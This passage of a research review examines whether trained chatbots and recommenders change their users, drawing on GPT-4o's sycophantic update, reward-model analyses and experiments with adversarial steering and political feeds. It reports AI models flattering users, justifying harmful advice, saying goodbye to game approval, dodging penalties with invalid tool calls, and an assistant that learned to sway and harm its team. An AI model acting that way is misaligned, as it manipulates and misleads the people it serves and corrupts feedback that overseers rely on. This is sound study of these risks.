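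Language models used as judges could detect the more blatant behavior in conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester usually doesn't have those conversations. The judges also often missed subtler steering. Asking the trained model for its reasoning didn't help much, because the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Hearts from real users

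Han and colleagues tested approval training on users of Meta's chatbot, who could respond to a reply with a heart and did so about once per thousand replies. People who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. The researchers therefore chose hearts as a stand-in for longer-term satisfaction, much as Pinterest uses saves and downloads to predict return visits.

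The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would give a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. They then used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three. A live test assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

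| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

A gain of 28% means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

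Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in reply after reply. It had learned to do this because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation.

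This shortcut explains little of the total gain. If the extra farewells were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would account for about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from changes in tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The study measured approval and did not test whether users' preferences had changed. Because the live test assigned users at random, it supports the claim that the new versions caused the extra hearts. But users might have given more hearts because they liked the replies better or because using the chatbot had made them more willing to give hearts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first effect learning and the second steering.

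The reward model's scores provide a rough check on whether users changed during the test. The model scored replies to a fixed set of prompts based on what earlier users had liked, so a change in users could not affect the scores. The scores rose by about 18% and 33% for the two versions, more than the number of hearts did. The live results therefore give no sign that users changed, but this is weak evidence because training against a reward model can inflate its scores.

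Jackson and colleagues found that a coding model learned other shortcuts when trained on real users at Cursor. Their pipeline originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make such requests to avoid a bad score on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected both problems. In a live test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These figures don't measure whether users' standards had changed.

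### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the chatbot's memory of users might have made the problem worse in some cases. The company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

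Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

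Later reporting suggests that longer-term measures could also favor such a model. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation that Slashdot and The Decoder summarized. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder describes daily and weekly return rates as key measures of success. In August 2025, OpenAI stated in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

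A company that chooses between versions of a model by return rates is selecting for what users do later, even if it trains each version only on immediate ratings. This selection could reveal an incentive that the inner training hides, as the outer loop can in population-based training, but these accounts don't show that the model had learned to make people return.

Problems had also appeared before the April update, so the new reward can't explain all of them. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

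Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after the rollback. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day and that some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Their attachment doesn't show whether GPT-4o had changed what they wanted from a chatbot, because people who had always wanted a warm companion would also have been the most likely to keep using it.

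### When approval favors agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training can increase agreement with false beliefs while users stay the same. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a reply and $r(x,y)$ its reward. In an idealized form of the usual training, the new model's probability of giving the reply is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

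where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 2$ to 65%. If corrections earned more, the same training would make agreement rarer.

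To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average and reduced it on the others.

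Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, as users do with thumbs-up buttons. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief.

Human ratings don't favor agreement everywhere, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons between replies. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

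The exceptions matter for training on users' approval. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on a public platform, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. This fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, which could explain the gap.

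Giving a model information about a user can make it agree with that user more, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of a fictional user immediately before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A chatbot that stores notes about its users can therefore tailor its agreement to each of them, even though they all share one model. The study measured the models' replies, not whether the replies changed anyone.

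### Evidence of changed beliefs, actions and values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on users in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

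In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of each of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward replies that support the distortions. The researchers also used a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among up to 32 replies to each test prompt. This did not substantially change the share of replies that supported the distortions. A reward model trained on broader criteria can therefore create different incentives from raw approval.

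The researchers also found signs that some users had changed. Some adopted conspiracy theories after Claude validated them, and acted on those beliefs, for example by ending relationships. These conversations also received more thumbs-up than average, and most of the users still held the beliefs. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Conversations with signs that users had sent such messages received fewer thumbs-up than average, probably because users often expressed their regret in them. Someone who regretted a message a week later might never return to change the rating.

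Sharma and colleagues found no evidence of changed values, but their method could detect such a change only if the user recognized it within the same conversation. A single transcript would not show a gradual change over months, whereas randomized studies of social media feeds can follow the same people over time.

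## Evidence from people and working platforms

Simulated users respond to a recommender however their designers choose, so researchers have to study real people to find out whether a trained policy can steer them, and whether working recommenders change their users because training rewarded the change. Experiments on volunteers show that steering is possible, at least in simple tasks. Field experiments have found that feeds can change people's opinions, but they don't show whether training rewarded those changes.

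### Steering people in a simple choice task

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained policies to push people toward choices that the researchers had picked in advance. A policy needs far more attempts to learn this than volunteers could provide, so the researchers trained it on a stand-in for people:

1. They fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one trial to the next, so it can predict a person's next choice from everything that person has done so far.
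2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, against it. The adversary's reward depended on how well the simulated person's choices served the researchers' goal.
3. They let the adversary run the task for new volunteers, whom they recruited online.

In one task, volunteers chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. Each choice produced either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 payoffs over the whole task, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more often.

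The researchers fitted the stand-in to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 volunteers. The volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time on average, although both squares offered the same number of payoffs. The stand-in had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer.

In simulations, the adversary timed the target's payoffs for trials when the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's payoffs for trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The person would therefore see the target's payoffs but miss most of the other square's. Someone who picks the target on 90% of the trials when the other square would have paid will find only two or three of that square's 25 payoffs.

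The adversary usually began by rewarding the target choice several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, occasional rewards were enough to keep them there, and the adversary saved the rest for later. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed the other square's rewards on the trial right after such an attempt, when the person had already switched back.

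These tactics worked well only on the kind of learner they were made for. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning agents, and the agents chose the target 73.4% of the time. The rate was only 58.1% when the same adversary was used against the network fitted to people, and 55.2% when the adversary trained on human data was used against Q-learners. A strategy that a recommender learns on simulated users could likewise lose most of its effect if real people respond differently.

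### Provoking mistakes and building trust

In one of the other two tasks, a test of self-restraint, volunteers saw 350 shapes, 90% of them of one kind. They had to press a key for the common kind and not press it for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how a volunteer was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It placed more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to slip, but still spread them out because a cluster would have made people more careful.

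The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Volunteers played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The stand-in was based on how 232 people had played against a trustee that repaid random amounts.

One version of the adversary, designed to earn as much as possible, played against 209 volunteers. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. Its early generosity gave up some earnings to encourage larger transfers later. For example, if a cautious investor sends 4 units, which become 12, a trustee that returns 9 keeps only 3. If the investor then sends 16 units in the next round, the trustee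 receives 48 and can keep 36 even after returning a quarter.

The trust game shows that a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed can also work on real people, in a setting where the early sacrifice brings a return within minutes.

A second version of the adversary, designed to leave both players with equal earnings, played against 155 volunteers. It produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random or the selfish trustee. The method therefore steers people toward whatever its reward specifies, including outcomes they might welcome.

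None of the tasks tested whether volunteers' values changed. The volunteers made small-stakes choices over a short session, and those in the first task may simply have formed a false belief about which square paid better. The researchers also rewarded the adversary directly for successful steering, whereas a recommender rewarded for clicks would first have to learn that steering users brings more clicks.

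The same limitation applies to *Learning to Lie* (2025), which studied teams of people working with an AI assistant. The designers gave the assistant the goal of harming its team. It learned a model of how its teammates' trust changed, used that model to sway the group's decisions, and succeeded in harming the team.

### How steering changes a person's responses

George, Iyer and colleagues examined what adversaries of this kind do to people in the two-square task and the self-restraint task in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fitted networks with only four units, few enough to map how the whole system behaves. They then looked for *fixed points*, levels of preference at which the fitted model stays while the same event repeats, such as choosing a particular square and getting nothing.

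In the two-square task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, or from a 44% to a 75% chance of making a given choice. People who repeatedly went unrewarded now leaned toward that choice instead of slightly away from it. The result fits the tactic of giving rewards only occasionally, since a person used to gaps between rewards has little reason to switch after a miss. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changed how people responded to rewards in general, rather than just nudging them one trial at a time.

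They also report that a person's fixed points at baseline predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. But if susceptibility means the change from baseline, a slope close to −1 would also appear when everyone ends up in about the same place, because those who started further away would have moved further.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on this work. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity logs and flag any fixed point that drifted outside the normal range. This could help find users whose behavior has changed unusually. But a redesigned app or a major news event could also change how people respond, so a flag would not show that a person or an algorithm had engineered the change.

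### Recommenders that count later rewards

Several companies have deployed recommenders that count rewards beyond the next click, though the horizon and the reward vary widely. The YouTube policy that Chen, Beutel and colleagues described added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. YouTube later also deployed Wu's ranking function.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Meta, then called Facebook, used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The reward counted people's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The system replaced a supervised one for some types of notification, and activity rose.

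A system at Kuaishou probably has the longest horizon. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a policy for shortening the total time between a user's visits. They reported that Kuaishou had fully launched it and that retention improved. According to Matveev and colleagues, Kuaishou's newer OneRec system does not optimize long-term reward.

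These horizons limit which incentives training can reveal. A policy trained on rewards over a few hours could learn to put someone in the mood for more videos that evening, but it would get no credit for creating an interest that took months to develop. A policy rewarded for return visits could get credit for building a habit, if the habit formed quickly enough for training to connect it with particular recommendations.

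The gains that these companies reported, like the extra hearts in Meta's chatbot test, could come from better recommendations or from changed users.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google developed a way to separate these two explanations in advertising. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examined how people's willingness to click on search ads changed with experience. It called a decline *ads blindness* and an increase *ads sightedness*.

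An ordinary experiment can't isolate what people learn from ads, because two groups that see different ads will click at different rates even if neither has learned anything. The researchers therefore showed both groups the same ads after the experiment. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the difference had to come from what people had learned during the experiment.

They found that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on earlier, including the pages the ads led to. People learned to ignore ads after poor ones and to pay attention to them after good ones. Google used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. It then gave ad quality more weight in its auctions and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

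A hypothetical example shows why a company might do this. If an extra ad raises clicks by 5% at first but gradually makes people 8% less willing to click, clicks end up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of their original level, a loss of 3.4%. A system that counted later clicks would therefore not show the ad, though a myopic one would.

This is one of the clearest measurements of a working system changing how its users respond, although it measured a habit of attention, which is very different from a political opinion. It also complicates the usual worry about long horizons, because Google had a financial reason to influence its users' later behavior, and the way to do so was to show them fewer and better ads.

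### Twenty minutes of slanted videos

The best evidence on political opinions comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments about gun control or the minimum wage, which they report in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

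In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. One version of the site offered two videos from each side of the issue. The other offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the opposite side. The recommendations came from YouTube's network, which the researchers rearranged to make the recommendations more or less slanted. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

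With the slanted version, the share of liberal videos among those people chose rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 points for conservatives. But the slanted version offered more videos from the same side, and choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that anyone's taste had changed. A platform that inferred its users' preferences from their clicks could easily mistake this change in viewing for a change in taste.

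Policy opinions barely moved. Only two of the groups showed a significant effect, both in the same experiment, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The studies were large enough to reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. They also detected an effect of the starting video on moderates who then received slanted recommendations, which makes it less likely that the measure was too crude.

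In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the idea that recommenders radicalize people by leading them to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched fixed sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

These results count against the claim that a single session with a slanted recommender radicalizes large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about recommenders that adapt to each person, because the YouTube recommendations in the study did not depend on anyone's viewing history. The researchers also set the rule for the slant themselves, so no learning system was selecting the videos most likely to change a given viewer.

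### Ten days with less hostility

In a longer experiment, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered posts in participants' own X feeds when they opened the site. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic norms. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

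The study ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without any change, the extension moved hostile political posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds. Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare shifts of this size with about three years of change in American society. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates.

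The experiment is good evidence that what a feed shows can change how people feel about each other. A feed would benefit from this change only if the colder feelings also led to more engagement later. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the test was not very sensitive. The repost rate was 1.07% in the group that saw more hostility and 0.52% in the control group, and even this roughly twofold difference was not significant.

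*Science* published the study a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw less hostile content also spent less time on X. If hostile posts do hold people's attention, a feed ranked for immediate engagement would show them even if they left people's feelings unchanged. Any increase in hostility between the parties would be a side effect.

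### Seven weeks with X's own algorithm

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking rule that X was using in the summer of 2023, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested their own. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts only from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers paid users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study.

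About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these users, the ones who switched to the algorithm differed from those who stayed in several ways:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
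| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. It did not detectably change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The shifts seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

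People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed. It promoted posts by political activists, and people who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts stay in a person's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not.

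The two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they may also differ in personality or other ways that the researchers could not measure. But if the explanation is right, it changes how to read earlier null results from experiments that turned an algorithm off. For example, a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Turning the algorithm off tests whether its effects wear off, and they may not if people keep following the accounts it led them to.

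The changes in people's follow lists are also an example of auto-induced distributional shift. The algorithm's choices changed whom people followed, which affects both what the algorithm can learn about them and what it shows them next.

### Why an effect does not reveal an incentive

X's algorithm could have shifted opinions for at least three reasons. It may have promoted posts that get a lot of engagement, which happened to include many by conservative activists. This is plausible because posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The platform's owner may have preferred conservative activists' posts, a possibility Gauthier and colleagues raise when they note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. Or the algorithm may have learned that people with more conservative opinions would use X more.

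Only the last of these is an incentive to change users, and the experiment provides no direct evidence for it. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched to the algorithmic feed. But that feed was also more entertaining, and people might have used it just as much if their opinions had stayed the same.

Shifts can occur without an incentive, as in the simulations of Kalimeris and colleagues. An experiment that finds no shift also does not rule out an incentive, because the learner may not have learned to act on it yet, or may be changing something the survey did not measure, such as people's habits.

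### Changes that short studies can miss

If a recommender moved people's opinions by 0.002 a week on the scale Liu and colleagues used, the shift after seven weeks would be 0.014, too small for their experiments to detect reliably. After a year, it would be 0.104, more than twice the largest effect they found. They acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of exposure over months or years.

Small effects do not necessarily add up over time. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale while they were using the feed, but there was no significant difference in emotions after the experiment. A change in opinion might fade in the same way, or it might stop growing after the first few weeks.

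An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a recommender shifted 2% of its users by half the scale and left the others alone, the average would move by only 1% of the scale. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to target a group making up just 2% of its users. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to know in advance who was vulnerable or follow far more people.

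Randomly assigning individual users also misses effects that reach everyone on the platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people thought worse of their political opponents right after reading posts chosen by X's engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed. It also points out that ranking can influence what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. The control group sees those posts too, so a comparison of the two groups would not measure this effect.

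### Data that could separate the two

Platforms could find out much more than outside researchers can, because they control both the training and the feed. Google's method for ads suggests a starting point. A platform could train two policies on the same reward, one myopic and one with a long horizon, and assign users to them at random for six months. It could then show everyone the same content for a month. Suppose the results were as follows:

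| Policy during the six months | Daily viewing during the six months | Daily viewing afterward, with the same content |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Long-horizon | 66 minutes | 64 minutes |

If equal shares of each group stayed on the platform, the 4-minute difference in the last column would have to come from the users, since the content no longer differed. The long-horizon policy would have changed its users into people who watch more. Surveys before and after could help show whether they had new interests, a stronger habit or more trust in the app.

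In the final month, everyone would have to see the same content, not just use the same algorithm. Giving everyone a chronological feed after the experiment on X would not have met this requirement, because people who had used the algorithm now followed different accounts.

Even a clear difference between the policies might be a side effect of the longer horizon, since the long-horizon policy might have explored more, found better videos and won users over with them. Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice like the selfish trustee's. The platform would look for recommendations that lower engagement when they appear but raise the same users' response to other content later. If the long-horizon policy chose them much more often than the myopic one, and mainly for users whose later response they raised, this would be hard to explain without the reward for changing users.

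Ordinary logs aren't enough for this analysis, because a recommender chooses what to show people based on factors that also affect how they change over time. The platform would have to randomize some recommendations, record the probability of showing each one, and follow users long enough for any change to appear.

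## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

If a platform tests a new recommendation policy on its users, it can learn that the policy shifts their preferences only after some have already shifted. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting these shifts before deployment. The platform would use records of how people responded to earlier recommenders to build simulated users, then measure how their preferences changed under the new policy. If the designers didn't trust the predicted shift, they could reject the policy or retrain it with a penalty for shifting preferences.

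In the simulated news site and political feed, researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to learn these rules from data. They still have to assume how people choose among the items they are shown, because otherwise they could not determine preferences from a record of choices.

### From choices to preferences

At each step $t$, the recommender shows the user a set of items, called a *slate* $s_t$, and the user picks one item, $x_t$. The platform records both but can't observe the user's preferences, $u_t$. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, preferences and items are represented as lists of numbers, and an item's value to a user is the inner product $x_t \cdot u_t$.

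A *choice model* links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of items in the slate that are of type $x$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose what they value most. Suppose a slate is half news and half sports, and a user values news at 0.5 and sports at −0.5. The user picks news 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 4$.

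A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reads a user's past slates and choices. It outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, in the form of a probability distribution over what they might be. The choice model turns this belief into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

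Training adjusts the network so that these predictions give a higher probability to the choices in the records. The records don't include users' true preferences, so the network has to form estimates of them that explain what people picked, including how their picks changed after different slates. In this way it learns the user dynamics without anyone specifying them.

### Running simulated users forward

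To forecast how an existing user would respond to a new policy, the method repeats four steps:

1. The network reads the user's history and outputs a belief about their next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice, using the probabilities that follow from the belief and the choice model.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history.

Averaging over many such runs gives a forecast for each future step. Starting from an empty history gives a forecast for new users.

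This procedure starts from people as they are now, and the current recommender may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate how each user would have developed if another policy had served them from the beginning. One additional network infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under the other policy. No record shows the same person under two policies, so the researchers trained the forward network to reproduce the choices people actually made. It did somewhat worse than the other networks. It starts from only estimated preferences and lacks information about other things that affect how people change, such as what they expect the feed to show them.

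### Which changes to accept

A forecast of where preferences will go doesn't say whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define harmful changes. They list a few changes that designers would be willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and flag policies whose effects differ greatly from these. They use two references:

- *Initial preferences* treat any change from where the user started as suspect.
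- *Natural shifts* allow for the fact that people change anyway. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who knew all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute the changes that would occur under a recommender that picks at random.

They measure how far a policy $\pi$ takes users from a reference by

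$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

For each item the user chose under the policy, the distance counts the item's value to the user at that moment minus the value it would have had under the reference preferences. In slides on the method, Carroll and colleagues illustrate preferences as a range from dry journalism to sensationalized news. If a sensational story is worth 0.9 to a reader now but would have been worth −0.5 to them at the start, choosing it adds 1.4 to the distance. A story worth 0.7 under both sets of preferences adds nothing.

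The formula isn't a true distance. It covers only items people chose, so it can miss interests they lose. If a feed shows someone only jazz until they no longer care for folk, but they like jazz as much as before, the distance is zero. It can also be negative, when people come to value their choices less than they once would have. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could substitute another measure.

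To penalize shifts, they subtract $\nu_1$ times the distance from initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from natural shifts. With $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the preferences a user would have had under the random recommender, the objective becomes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big].$$

Each term rewards something different:

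- $x_t \cdot u_t$ rewards items that people value when they choose them, however they came to value them.
- $x_t \cdot u_0$ rewards items that they would have valued when they arrived.
- $x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ rewards items that they would have valued after the same amount of time with a random feed.

The experiments gave all three terms equal weight ($\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$). If the two penalty weights added up to 1, the term for what people currently value would drop out. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as a hedge between imperfect definitions of value. A system optimized only to stay close to initial preferences, for example, would act to keep people from changing at all.

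The penalty reduces the incentive to shift users' preferences, whereas some other methods try to remove it. A shift still improves the penalized objective if it raises current engagement by more than it lowers the other two terms.

### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues needed to know people's true preferences to check the forecasts, so they wrote rules for a population of test users. Preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the catalog covers all directions equally.

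Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The consistency $\beta$ has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. By the choice formula, a user at 80 degrees who sees an even mix of content picks items worth 0.45 on average, while a user at 270 degrees picks items worth 0.86. A policy can therefore gain much more engagement by moving people to 270 degrees, where they are more predictable. This setup builds in the incentive that Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, had described in his book.

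The test users also adapt their preferences to what they expect to see. After each slate, they expect later slates to contain even more of whatever was most common in it. If a slate was 60% news and 40% sports, they expect 77% news. They then tend to move toward preferences that would make the expected content more enjoyable. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.

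The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories, each with ten slates and choices. The researchers used 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. The network's estimates of users' next preferences were almost as good as the best possible estimates given the true rules of preference change. The network also reproduced how the whole population's preferences would drift under a random feed.

They then trained recommendation policies with a discount factor of 0 (myopic) or 0.99 (long-horizon reinforcement learning). Without a penalty, reinforcement learning moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic policy had a similar but much weaker effect. Under the random feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other region of consistent choices.

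The table gives each policy's total score on the test users. The last two policies were trained only in the learned simulator and had never interacted with the test users before.

| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
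| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator, unpenalized | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator, penalized | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement, but the items it recommended would have had slightly negative value to the same users under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this pattern. The myopic policy's engagement rose with the penalty, but this may be an accident, since the researchers describe how penalized myopic policies behave as somewhat arbitrary.

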